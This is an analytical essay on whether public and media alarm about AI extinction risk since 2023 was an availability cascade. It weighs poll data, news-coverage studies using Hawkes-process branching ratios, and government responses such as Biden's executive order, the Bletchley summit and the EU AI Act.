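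An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic's head of alignment research had already written publicly that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. Employees were saying much the same about the general danger in private as their managers were saying in public, but they differed over whether the managers would act on it.

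Mills's account has the weaknesses of any story built on anonymous sources. More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news report but a tiny share of the two companies' staff, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to call a reporter. "Many" could mean a tenth of the researchers or most of them. The sources' anonymity also has an innocent explanation, because any company would forbid its staff to discuss unreleased products.

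### Hidden opinion that surfaces at once

In *Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran tried to explain the sudden fall of communism, which he and Sunstein later used as an example of a cascade. Many East Europeans had privately disliked their governments for years but supported them in public because open opposition was dangerous. Each had a threshold for joining a protest, like the people in Granovetter's square, so private discontent could grow without visible signs. When a few people protested and survived, others followed, and the speed of the regimes' collapse surprised almost everyone.

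This fits the AI researchers of 2023 better than the idea that a mistaken belief spread among them. Their anonymous estimates were about the same before and after the surge, so if anything spread, it was mainly willingness to speak. This may also fit September 2026. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, wrote that he had been talking to AI workers about the danger for weeks, on and off the record, before Coxon's resignation made headlines.

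The comparison also fails in some ways. Most East Europeans who kept quiet had wanted a different government, whereas most researchers in 2023 expected AI to turn out well and saw catastrophe as a serious but unlikely possibility. Their opinion also wasn't really hidden, since anyone could have read in 2017 that the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. But a number in a research paper attracted far less attention than Hinton's name. The staff whom Mills interviewed in 2026 had new evidence from their own laboratories, and many of them may have changed their minds because of what the models did, regardless of what their colleagues were saying.

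Kuran also noticed that pressure persists after a revolution but often changes direction, so that people who were content with the old order start claiming they had always opposed it. Something similar could happen at an AI company whose chief scientist has signed a public warning. A junior colleague who thinks the danger is exaggerated would have a reason to keep quiet, or even to sign. An anonymous poll at the companies whose employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* would show how many employees are in that position.

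## Measuring a cascade in news coverage of AI risk

Anonymous surveys suggest that most AI researchers were about as worried after the warnings of 2023 as before them. A cascade could still have occurred in newspapers, where reporters read one another's stories and editors follow up on stories their rivals have printed. Because articles are dated, researchers can count them over time and look for the pattern a cascade would produce.

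### What a cascade would leave behind

In Kuran and Sunstein's model, each expression of a belief makes further expressions more likely. If fear of AI spread through the press this way, the coverage should look different than it would if reporters had covered events as they happened.

| Sign of a cascade | Possible measure | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Stories prompt more stories without new events | Average number of further articles that each article triggers | Real events on several days running |
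| Many outlets repeat a few original sources | Share of articles that rely on the ten most-quoted people or documents | A subject with few experts |
| Outlets start to use the same words | Share of sentences that repeat phrases from earlier articles | Everyone quoting the same short statement |
| Doubters disappear | Share of quoted experts who are sceptical, compared with the share in anonymous surveys | Doubters persuaded by new evidence |

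AI news relied on a few voices long before 2023. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, cite a study of 30 years of American and British coverage in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. They also cite a sample of 3,098 articles from four outlets, more than 200 of them by Cade Metz, the reporter who later broke the news that Hinton had left Google. Because a few voices normally dominate the subject, their dominance would be a sign of a cascade only if their share grew during the scare.

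Converging language in 2023 would also be hard to interpret because the 22-word CAIS statement was short enough for every outlet to print in full. A better measure would follow how the wording changed afterwards. *How News Evolves?* (2021) did this for coverage of the actor Jussie Smollett and of Flight 752, the Ukrainian airliner shot down over Iran, by tracking how later articles added to, extended or altered the statements in earlier ones. Altered statements in entertainment outlets led to more additions and extensions than those in major news outlets.

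The 2023 survey of AI researchers provides a benchmark for the last sign, since just over half of respondents attributed concern about future AI risk mainly to misunderstandings. If sceptics made up a far smaller share of the researchers quoted in newspapers that year, and that share kept falling, that would suggest an unavailability cascade. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

Researchers who study news often delete duplicate articles that could be evidence of a cascade. Ryazanov and colleagues removed 4,827 complete or near duplicates from the 15,539 articles they had collected, although some were there only because one article had matched several search terms. Removing duplicates makes sense for studying what the news contains, but someone looking for a cascade would want to count the copies.

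### How one article leads to others

The Hawkes process is the usual tool for measuring whether events trigger more events. Seismologists use a version of it for aftershocks, and others have applied it to financial trades and social media posts. It divides events into two kinds, which *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017) calls immigrants and offspring. In news coverage, an immigrant is an article that responds to something in the world, such as a resignation, and an offspring is an article that appears because of an earlier article.

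The expected rate of new articles at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ(*t*) + *n* Σ *h*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)

Here μ(*t*) is the rate of articles that respond to outside events, and the sum runs over all earlier articles, which appeared at times *t*ᵢ. The function *h* describes how an article's influence is spread over the following hours or days. It integrates to 1, so the branching ratio *n* is the average number of further articles that each article triggers directly.

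Suppose a resignation leads to one story. That story triggers *n* more on average, those trigger *n*² more, and so on. If *n* is below 1, the average total is 1 + *n* + *n*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *n*), which is 2 stories when *n* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 50 when it is 0.98. If *n* is above 1, the coverage may grow without limit.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013) explain in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* that *n* is also the fraction of all events triggered by earlier events, provided that outside events arrive at a steady rate and *n* is below 1. With *n* at 0.9, nine in ten articles would be triggered by other articles. When *n* is this close to 1, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the total number of articles expected from one event. If an estimate of 0.9 could be off by 0.05 either way, that total might be anywhere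 from 7 to 20.

Wang, Madugula and Thavamani (2026), in *Stochastics of News Article Propagation*, a student project, fitted the model to 2,702 articles from the 91 days after the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas. In their simplest version, the expected number of articles each day is a constant plus *n* times the previous day's number. This version gave an *n* of 0.61, but it predicted about 12 articles for the first day, when there were 489. A better version added a burst of coverage caused by the shooting itself, which faded within a couple of days. The estimate of *n* rose to 0.72, which would mean that each article responding directly to the shooting led, on average, to a total of between three and four articles, including itself.

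The 0.72 probably includes some responses to real events. Police continued to investigate the shooting and politicians argued about gun laws, and the model would have attributed most stories about either to earlier articles, because it is based only on the tendency of days with heavy coverage to follow one another.

The students also analyzed coverage of Hurricane Harvey, which struck Texas in the same year, and got an *n* of about 0.95. That would mean 20 articles for each one that responded directly to the storm. They suspected the estimate was too high because their broad search terms let in business stories that mentioned the hurricane in passing. A search for articles containing "AI" and "extinction" would have the same problem, because it would include film reviews and stories about using AI to protect endangered species.

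### Fast and slow fades

The way a burst of attention rises and falls is another clue to its cause. *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function* (Crane and Sornette, 2008) begins with two examples from internet searches. Searches for "tsunami" jumped after the Asian tsunami of December 2004 and then died away. Searches for "Harry Potter movie" climbed for some time before a film came out and fell at about the same pace afterwards.

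They then examined daily views of nearly five million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90% had little activity or looked random. The remaining 500,000 or so had bursts of views, and they sorted these videos by the share of views that came on the busiest day. After the peak, views fell roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ *t*ᵖ, where *t* is the number of days since the peak and a larger *p* means a faster fall.

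| Type of burst | Share of views on the peak day | Typical *p* | Daily views ten days after the peak, compared with one day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock that hardly spreads | 80% or more | 1.4 | 4% |
| Outside shock that then spreads from person to person | 20–80% | 0.6 | 25% |
| Gradual build-up by word of mouth | 20% or less | 0.2 | 63% |

The explanation is that people take time to react. When a shock doesn't spread, only the people it reached directly respond, and most do so quickly. When each viewer brings in nearly one more, friends of friends keep arriving later, which slows the decline. Crane and Sornette showed that one assumption about reaction times could account for all three values of *p*. They also found that the videos that faded slowest had grown most before their peak, as the theory predicts.

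This is good evidence about videos, which people usually find through a friend, a link or the front page, but it is harder to apply to news. Studios advertise films for months, so the searches for Harry Potter may have built up because of posters and trailers, which are outside influences. Attention to AI could build up the same way before a summit that governments have announced.

A burst can also begin with a shock and continue as a cascade, as in the middle row of the table. The launch of ChatGPT was plainly a shock, but showing that the attention began with an outside event would not rule out a cascade in the months that followed.

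Those months also brought new products and open letters, each of which could produce its own stories. *Expecting to be HIP* (2016), which extended the model to online popularity, argues that attention can rise and fall several times because outside influences keep arriving while people react to one another. According to *Response Functions to Critical Shocks in Social Sciences*, inside and outside causes are "intimately entangled" most of the time. A slow decline in coverage after ChatGPT would fit either a cascade or a steady supply of AI news.

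### How a calculation can find a cascade that isn't there

The Hawkes model can greatly overestimate *n* when the normal level of activity changes. Filimonov and Sornette fitted it to random events that did not influence one another but whose average rate shifted from one period to the next. The true *n* was 0, but the estimates were close to 1. They used this result to dispute a claim that financial markets constantly operate near *n* = 1. Their own estimates for trading in American stock-index futures were 0.7 to 0.8.

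AI coverage went through such a shift. Ryazanov and colleagues found an average of 132 articles a month (about 4 a day) in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and 842 a month (about 28 a day) in the six months after it. Even if every article had appeared independently, busy days would still tend to follow busy days, because nearly all the busy days came after the launch. Regressing each day's count on the previous day's over the whole year would then give a slope of about 0.9. Someone who took that slope for *n* would conclude that each outside event had produced ten articles, when the true figure was one.

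A few extreme gaps between events can also push the estimate of *n* up, as can regular cycles, such as the strong weekly one in newspapers. Wang and colleagues found that their model of the Las Vegas coverage left a clear seven-day pattern unexplained. But a study that covers a short period will tend to underestimate *n*, because it misses the influence of articles published before the period began.

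### Comparing one scare with all the others

Most studies of media amplification chart the rise in coverage of a single topic, such as Zika or swine flu, so they can't show whether it stood out from other risks in the news at the time. Bryce and colleagues therefore collected risk stories of every kind published by 17 national American outlets between January 2000 and July 2021. They searched for articles containing the word "risk" and at least one related word, such as "harm" or "threat". After they removed duplicates and irrelevant topics, 271,854 articles remained.

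Software sorted the articles into topics, which the researchers grouped into seven categories, including health, geopolitics and technology. Within each category, they removed seasonal patterns and long-term trends and then found 237 days with unusually heavy coverage. To count as a signal event, a story had to account for at least two such days within 30 days, with at least 15 articles on each day.

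Only 14 events passed, including the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima accident and several stages of the Covid pandemic. Coverage of these events made up about 3% of the articles and lasted 40 days per event on average. The 2009 swine flu outbreak and the 2014 Ebola outbreak did not qualify, though a study of either one alone would have found a striking surge in coverage.

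Tracking all risks together also shows which topics lose coverage when one story dominates. During the pandemic, risk news as a whole grew by 72%, but coverage of the opioid crisis and women's health shrank. The same approach could test whether warnings about extinction displaced news about other harms from AI.

Bryce and colleagues described coverage of Covid and the "War on Terror" as "cascading" amplification, meaning that it spread from one category of news to others. This differs from an availability cascade. Sports reporters, for example, wrote about Covid because it had stopped matches, and they would have done so even if no other journalist had been alarmed.

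Their sample ended 16 months before the launch of ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover the AI scare. Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise for later years. Anyone who does should be careful about removing long-term trends. That step prevents the general growth of AI news from looking like a scare, but it would also remove a cascade that built up slowly over two years.

### What studies of AI news have found

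News coverage expressed worry about AI before ChatGPT. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites an analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage that had already found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hopes for healthcare.

Ryazanov and colleagues studied how news coverage of AI changed around the launch of ChatGPT. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023 on 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites. Software labelled the sentences about AI by the type of situation they described, such as making a statement or giving a warning. After the launch, the share of these labels that were warnings roughly tripled. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

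Together, these percentages and the article counts imply that the number of articles mentioning danger rose from about 300 to about 2,260, more than sevenfold. The total number of articles about AI rose more than sixfold over the same period, so danger stories would have multiplied almost as much even if the share mentioning danger had stayed the same. A typical reader therefore met more warnings mainly because there was more news about AI.

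The content of the warnings changed as well. Two people each read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from before the launch and half from after it. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences, since many described AI as a protection against something else, and in about two thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase concerned particular abuses such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Vague references to the threat of AI roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the sentences, and some of these may have been about extinction.

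The study has two important gaps for anyone interested in extinction risk. It left out newspapers behind a paywall, such as the *New York Times*, in which Hinton explained why he had left Google. It also stopped the day after the extinction statement appeared, so it covers the pause letter and Hinton's departure but almost none of the reaction to the statement. The researchers found the articles through Google and noted signs that it favours recent pages, which may have exaggerated the growth.

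They also charted Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "AI" from October 2021 to October 2023. Searches rose sharply immediately after ChatGPT's launch, nearly four months before the pause letter, so the warnings cannot have started the rise. The chart is less useful for the period after March 2023, because people might have searched for "AI" for reasons unrelated to risk, such as getting help with homework. Data on searches about extinction would be more informative.

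Only a small share of AI news concerns extinction. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 that reported a harm or risk and to classify them. Existential risks, which included loss of control and AI-triggered war as well as extinction, appeared in 7.24% of these, or a little under 3% of all the articles. Half of the 16,312 mentioned societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third mentioned legal matters such as privacy and discrimination.

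The 7.24% figure is rough. In some categories, more than a third of GPT-4o's labels were ones that human readers had not chosen, though many were reasonable alternatives. The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls. For a study of cascades, the biggest limitation is that the figure is an average over almost three years. Existential risk could have appeared in 20% of such articles in June 2023 and 3% a year later, or its share could have been steady throughout.

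Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, covered the same period in six countries but used different categories. About 20% of the American articles that reported harms mentioned the safety, failures or limitations of AI systems. This figure isn't comparable with 7.24% because the category includes chatbots with weak safeguards as well as human extinction. The researchers noticed that, within this category, American outlets on the right focused on extinction and mass harm, while those on the left focused on weak safeguards. That would fit Kuran and Sunstein's idea that a cascade can spread through one group without reaching others. But the evidence is examples rather than counts, and outlets on the right supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles.

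*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) has the longest recent series, covering 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025. The share containing both an AI term and a risk term rose from 0.31% to 7.70%, most sharply after 2022. This share overstates coverage of AI risk because it would include an article about a company's new chatbot and its risky debts. Shen used software to find 18 recurring topics in the articles containing both terms, then dropped four after reading samples and finding little about harm from AI.

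Shen then matched the remaining topics to a standard list of AI risks. None matched the heading for the safety and failures of AI systems, which includes loss of control, although one article in the sample had a headline about a "godfather of AI" and human extinction. The business newspaper may have written too little about extinction for the software to identify it as a topic, or may have scattered its mentions through stories about regulation. Most peaks in the other topics followed identifiable events, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act, or concerned the electricity and water that data centres use. This suggests much of the newspaper's AI coverage responded to developments outside the newsroom.

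Fear did not spread to every subject involving AI. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about the use of chatbots and similar systems in health. They date from December 2022 to December 2024, when warnings about extinction peaked and then faded. Their tone was mostly positive and became more so. The risk they mentioned was usually inaccurate information, and posts on TikTok and Reddit mentioned risks less often than professional outlets did.

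### The test that is missing

There seems to be no published estimate of *n* for news about AI extinction. Existing studies measure topics and tone, which can show that alarm grew but not whether stories caused other stories. Shen came closest, using each day's amount of news to predict the next day's, separately for four kinds of AI risk: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and social and environmental harm. None of the four covers loss of control, and the purpose was to remove the predictable part of the news and study how share prices responded to the unpredicted part.

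A proper estimate would need better data than any of these studies had:

1. A fixed group of outlets from 2022 to 2026, including news agencies and newspapers with paywalls, with the hour of publication and all duplicates kept.
2. Labels that separate articles about extinction from those about other AI risks, with a sample checked by people.
3. A list of outside events, such as product launches, resignations and hearings, drawn up without looking at how much coverage they received.
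4. Matching data on all AI news and all risk news, so that a general rise in either does not look like a cascade.

Researchers could then compare a model in which articles trigger one another with one in which coverage responds only to outside events and to the changing level of AI news. They should fit the same models to a subject such as AI and copyright, which received the same boost from ChatGPT. If *n* were 0.9 for both, the method would probably be picking up the boom in AI news. A much higher *n* for extinction than for copyright would be stronger evidence of a cascade.

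Social media would be easier to study than news coverage. A daily count of the views of Jacob Coxon's resignation post, for example, would show how many came on the first day and how quickly views then declined. Neither news data nor view counts would show whether readers became more afraid. Measuring that would require opinion polls.

Even with good data, it is hard to tell whether early coverage causes later coverage, because important events tend to produce both. Researchers can address this by comparing similar warnings about AI, some published on quiet days and others on days with major unrelated news, such as an earthquake, when editors have little space for them. These warnings may get very different amounts of coverage at first for reasons unrelated to AI. If the ones published on quiet days also got more coverage several weeks later, the early stories probably caused some of the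 later ones.

This would take dozens of warnings, and only a few since 2023 have been as prominent as Hinton's. Researchers would have to include less prominent reports and letters, which may spread differently. Campaigners also choose when to publish and would avoid the day of an election, so only disasters and other surprises would be useful.

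## Did people alarm each other in 2023, or react separately to ChatGPT?

By April 2023, nearly half of American adults said they were concerned that AI might end the human race. They may have picked up that fear from one another. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and well-known scientists had begun to issue warnings. Any of these could have worried people even if nobody around them was alarmed. Campaigners could also have persuaded officials without much public involvement.

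| Explanation | When worry should rise | Who should change their minds | How firm the change should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | In steps, as more people voice alarm, even without new events | People who know little and see others worried, with sceptics following late | Fragile if people are copying, sturdier if they fear disapproval |
| Common shock | Soon after a product launch, before any campaign | Anyone who used or heard about the product, whatever their friends think | Lasts while the products stay impressive |
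| Expert testimony | After the open letters and Hinton's departure from Google | People who heard the warnings and trust scientists | Changes when expert opinion changes |
| Lobbying of officials | Policy moves while public worry stays level | Officials and their staff | Depends on who is in office |

The explanations overlap, because trusting an expert such as Hinton is also a way of learning from other people. Such learning becomes a cascade only when people copy others who have added no evidence.

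### What the polls found

Monmouth University (2023) asked about AI's threat to human existence in 2015 and again in late January 2023, two months before the pause letter. YouGov (2023) put a similar question to a very large sample on 3 April, 12 days after the letter. That question followed one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", so YouGov ran a second poll a few days later without the preamble and with AI listed among nine possible causes of extinction. Reuters and Ipsos published a poll on 17 May, which The Hill reported in *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future*. YouGov repeated its question in November (YouGov, 2023), in 2024 (YouGov, 2024) and twice in 2025 (YouGov, 2025).

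| Date | Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Monmouth University, 1,005 adults | Very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race's existence | 44% |
| 26–30 January 2023 | Monmouth University, 805 adults | The same | 55% |
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
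| 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov, 1,000 adult citizens | The same | 46% |
| 17 May 2023 (published) | Reuters/Ipsos, reported by The Hill | AI threatens humanity's future | 61% |
| 20 November 2023 | YouGov, 1,989 adults | Same as in April | 43% |
| 2024 | YouGov | The same | 39% |
| March 2025 | YouGov | The same | 37% |
| June 2025 | YouGov, 1,112 adult citizens | The same | 43% |

Worry about extinction was therefore common before the open letters of 2023, which came too late to cause the rise between the two Monmouth polls. The polls were eight years apart and do not show when in that period worry rose. ChatGPT may have caused some of the rise, since 60% of the January respondents had heard of products like it.

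The most publicised warnings came between YouGov's April and November polls, when Hinton left Google, hundreds of people signed the extinction statement and Britain held its summit. Yet the share of people who were concerned fell by three points, and the share who were not at all concerned rose from 17% to 23%. Concern might have jumped in June and faded by November, but a cascade that was still growing should have left more people worried. YouGov had not asked the question before the pause letter, so the letter's effect on concern is unknown.

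The 61% in the Ipsos poll and the 46% in April came from different questions, so the gap between them may not show a rise. People can agree that AI could threaten humanity's future without feeling concerned about it. News reports also differed. Reuters, in a story Daily Maverick published as *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023), wrote that people believed AI "could threaten civilisation", while The Hill wrote that they believed it was a threat.

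Worry about AI in general rose in 2023. Pew asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) reports that 37% were more concerned in November 2021, 38% in mid-December 2022 and 52% in the week to 6 August 2023, when 11,201 people responded. Between the last two polls, the share with mixed feelings fell from 46% to 36% and the share who were more excited fell from 15% to 10%, so most of the net change came from people who had been ambivalent.

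ChatGPT was only two weeks old when the December poll was taken. The next eight months included GPT-4 and all the main warnings, so a cascade, a common shock and expert testimony could each explain the rise in concern. Greater awareness of AI cannot explain it alone. The share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose only from 26% to 33%. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) shows that concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot and by 19 points among those who had heard a little, so what people were hearing, or whom they heard it from, had changed.

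General concern has stayed at its new level, between 50% and 52% every year from 2023 to 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). This fits a reaction to products people kept encountering better than it fits a consensus built on imitation, which should break easily. YouGov's figures show that concern about extinction was less stable.

### Did people react to the product or to the experts?

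Most of the worried people had never used ChatGPT. By March 2023 only 14% of American adults had used it, according to infoDOCKET's *A Majority of Americans Have Heard of ChatGPT* (2023), and by July 18% had, according to Pew Research Center (2023). Even if every user had been among the 52% of adults who were mainly concerned about AI that summer, about two thirds of the concerned would never have tried it.

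The shock must therefore have reached most people through news and conversation, though that alone does not make it a cascade. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) describes surveys from 2021 and 2023 in which adults became more confident in what AI could do. This fits the idea that people were responding to the technology. But a reader could learn from one article both that a chatbot could write essays and that its makers were frightened, and the polls cannot separate the effects of the two.

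In YouGov's second April poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This doesn't show that using AI made people worry, because the difference may partly reflect age. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over, and young people are probably more likely to use AI. People who used AI were also more concerned about some of the other possible causes of extinction, which using a chatbot is unlikely to explain.

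The differences between age groups also show how unsettled opinion was. Three months earlier, Monmouth had found the opposite pattern, with 61% of people aged 55 and over worried, compared with 46% of those under 35.

YouGov also ran an experiment, randomly giving people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. When the question mentioned no arguments, 57% supported a pause. When it mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one, 61% did. When it also included the critics' case, 60% did. With only about 330 people per version, a four-point difference could easily be chance. Hearing about the experts' call for a pause seems to have added little support, though many respondents may already have known about it.

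Few people had heard experts' warnings a year before ChatGPT's rise, and experts clearly brought the idea of extinction to a wider audience. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2019 argument by Neri and Cozman that experts' statements can make people more aware of existential risks that arise more from expert discussion than from actual incidents. But people can be aware of a risk without fearing it, and the polls show little sign that the experts' campaign in the spring and summer of 2023 made them fear extinction.

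### Agreeing with a pollster and caring about the issue

Survey questions about extinction suggest the idea to respondents. In YouGov's second April poll, a quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. AI came fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). When YouGov asked about human extinction without naming a cause, 43% were concerned, which is inconsistent with the higher figures for several specific causes. The AI researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave similarly inconsistent answers.

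Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, surveyed 2,444 American adults online about AI in April and weighted the answers to match the population. It estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, but 22% thought so when the period was 50 years. When asked to pick the most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

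People rarely mentioned AI unprompted. In April 2023 Gallup asked 1,013 adults to name the country's most important problem. About two of them gave an answer that Gallup classed as the advancement of computers or technology, while 18% named the government and 14% the economy in general. No more than 1% named technology in any month from December 2023 to June 2024, according to Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2024).

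Search data show a similar pattern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. They also tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk motivated people least, and those about jobs and children motivated them most. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about everyday harms instead, so they had a reason to welcome this result, but it agrees with the polls.

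The gap between belief and priority was still wide in 2026. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

In the Alar scare, parents stopped buying apples. In 2023 Americans said they were worried about AI, but more of them started using ChatGPT. This behaviour is consistent, because using a chatbot does not expose the user to a personal risk of extinction. Still, there was little sign of the mass pressure that Kuran and Sunstein thought could push governments into bad rules.

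### Whether the conditions for a cascade held

Most people had little first-hand information about AI risk. Only a third of adults had heard a lot about AI by August 2023, and people learn little from even heavy use of a chatbot about whether a far more powerful system could escape control. It is less clear that ignorance made people worry. In the January poll, people who followed AI news closely were about as worried about AI's threat to human existence as those who did not. In August, 58% of people who had heard a little about AI were mainly concerned, compared with 47% of those who had heard a lot.

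Some people also took up the concern more readily than others, but they did not split into camps that ignored one another. In the Ipsos poll, about 70% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2020 agreed that AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. The belief could have spread from one group to the other.

There is little evidence that ordinary people felt pressure to sound alarmed. Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what share of the population would say that extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. People who hide an embarrassing opinion may still report honestly what they think others believe. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% of respondents expressed the belief themselves. If that gap isn't just bad guessing, it suggests that some people hid their worry. Most respondents guessed 20% or less, so few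 can have thought that most people were alarmed.

The last condition is that doubts disappear from public discussion, and in 2023 they did not. LeCun, Gomez, Lazar and others dissented openly, and reporters quoted them. An unavailability cascade can silence doubters gradually, so whether they became harder to find over the year matters more than whether some spoke out. YouGov's polls suggest that doubters became more common among the public.

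The strongest evidence against a national availability cascade about extinction is that people continued to dissent openly. A smaller cascade, which polls of the general public would not detect, is still possible within what Kuran and Sunstein called a core of activists who share a political aim. It could have included signatories who joined after seeing eminent names and congressional staff who heard the same warnings from colleagues.

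The most likely explanation of public opinion is that ChatGPT was a common shock that raised general concern about AI, on top of an older and rather shallow worry about extinction. Social influence probably strengthened the reaction, since most people learned about ChatGPT from others, but the polls do not show by how much.

### Government responses

In Kasperson and colleagues' framework, alarm about a risk can have ripple effects such as new rules and agencies. But governments had several reasons to act on AI in 2023, and fear of extinction was not always one of them.

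President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. It also covered fraud, privacy, civil rights and jobs. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that Biden thought the government had been too slow to deal with social media. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and learning that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, described similar worries to Michigan Public (2023) about scams against the elderly, addictive social media and discrimination in housing.

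None of these is extinction. Reed came closest with an anecdote about the president finding "plenty more to worry about" in a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. If the story is more than a joke, it is an example of the availability heuristic.

The order does contain some of the specialists' concerns. It never uses the word "extinction" in its nearly 20,000 words (Scientific American's count), but it defined the models that needed most scrutiny partly by whether they could help make biological weapons or evade human control through deception. Fear of losing control therefore shaped one part of a much broader order, and lobbying is a plausible explanation. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND, which Open Philanthropy was helping to fund, had played a key role in the drafting. Labour and civil rights groups also lobbied for attention to the harm AI was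 already doing.

Voters had not demanded action on extinction, but they had favoured regulation since before the warnings. Rethink Priorities cites a November 2022 poll in which 82% of Americans supported government regulation of AI. In Monmouth's January poll, 55% wanted a federal agency for AI like the one that approves drugs. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research which found that when voters don't rank an issue highly, officials and interest groups mostly decide the policy. AI was such an issue in 2023.

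Concern about extinction had a clearer influence in Britain. Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement. In a speech on 26 October he quoted the statement in full, but acknowledged that some experts thought extinction would never happen and said nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk. He also wanted Britain to be a centre for AI safety, which would have been a reason to hold a summit anyway.

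At the Bletchley Park summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a declaration. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and of problems in keeping them under control, but it also covered bias and privacy and did not mention extinction. In London on the first day of the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris argued that people already harmed by AI, such as a pensioner who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm, face a threat that is existential for them. The US government would be unlikely to have sent her to make that argument if it had given in to pressure to talk about extinction.

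Around the time of the summit, Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes to test advanced models. Britain's grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up in April with £100 million, largely to help the country build and use AI. Safety became the taskforce's main job over the following months. That change is better evidence of the warnings' influence than the money, which was announced before Hinton left Google. The American institute was part of the standards agency that Biden's order had given much of the technical work.

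The alarm had the least influence on the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, and member governments had added provisions on general-purpose AI by early December 2022, too soon for ChatGPT to have had much effect. Committees of the European Parliament voted to impose duties on the makers of foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, on 11 May 2023, nearly three weeks before the extinction statement. ChatGPT's success was the obvious reason for the new urgency.

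In November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, partly to protect their own AI companies. In December, negotiators agreed on extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The dangers listed in the Act's explanatory text include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase appears in the Bletchley declaration, so officials evidently passed the concern from one document to the next, in words that few voters would have recognised as being about human extinction.

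## How attention to AI extinction risk fell after 2023 and returned

In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race kept falling after 2023. MarketingProfs reported that it was 36% around the start of December 2024, ten points below April 2023 and the lowest in the series. It had recovered to 45%, almost its April 2023 level, when YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 people the same question in late March and early April 2026.

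The recent polls each have a margin of error of about four points, so the fall and the recovery are probably both real, but neither was large. Even at the low point, the share of people concerned was about four-fifths of what it had been in April 2023. In Pew Research Center's polls, Americans' general concern about AI in daily life held steady while their concern about extinction fell.

### Why interest in a danger fades

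In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to many domestic problems rises and falls in a way that has little to do with whether the problem is getting better. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. The problem exists and some specialists worry about it, but most people have not noticed.
2. A striking event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem.
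3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them would have to make sacrifices.
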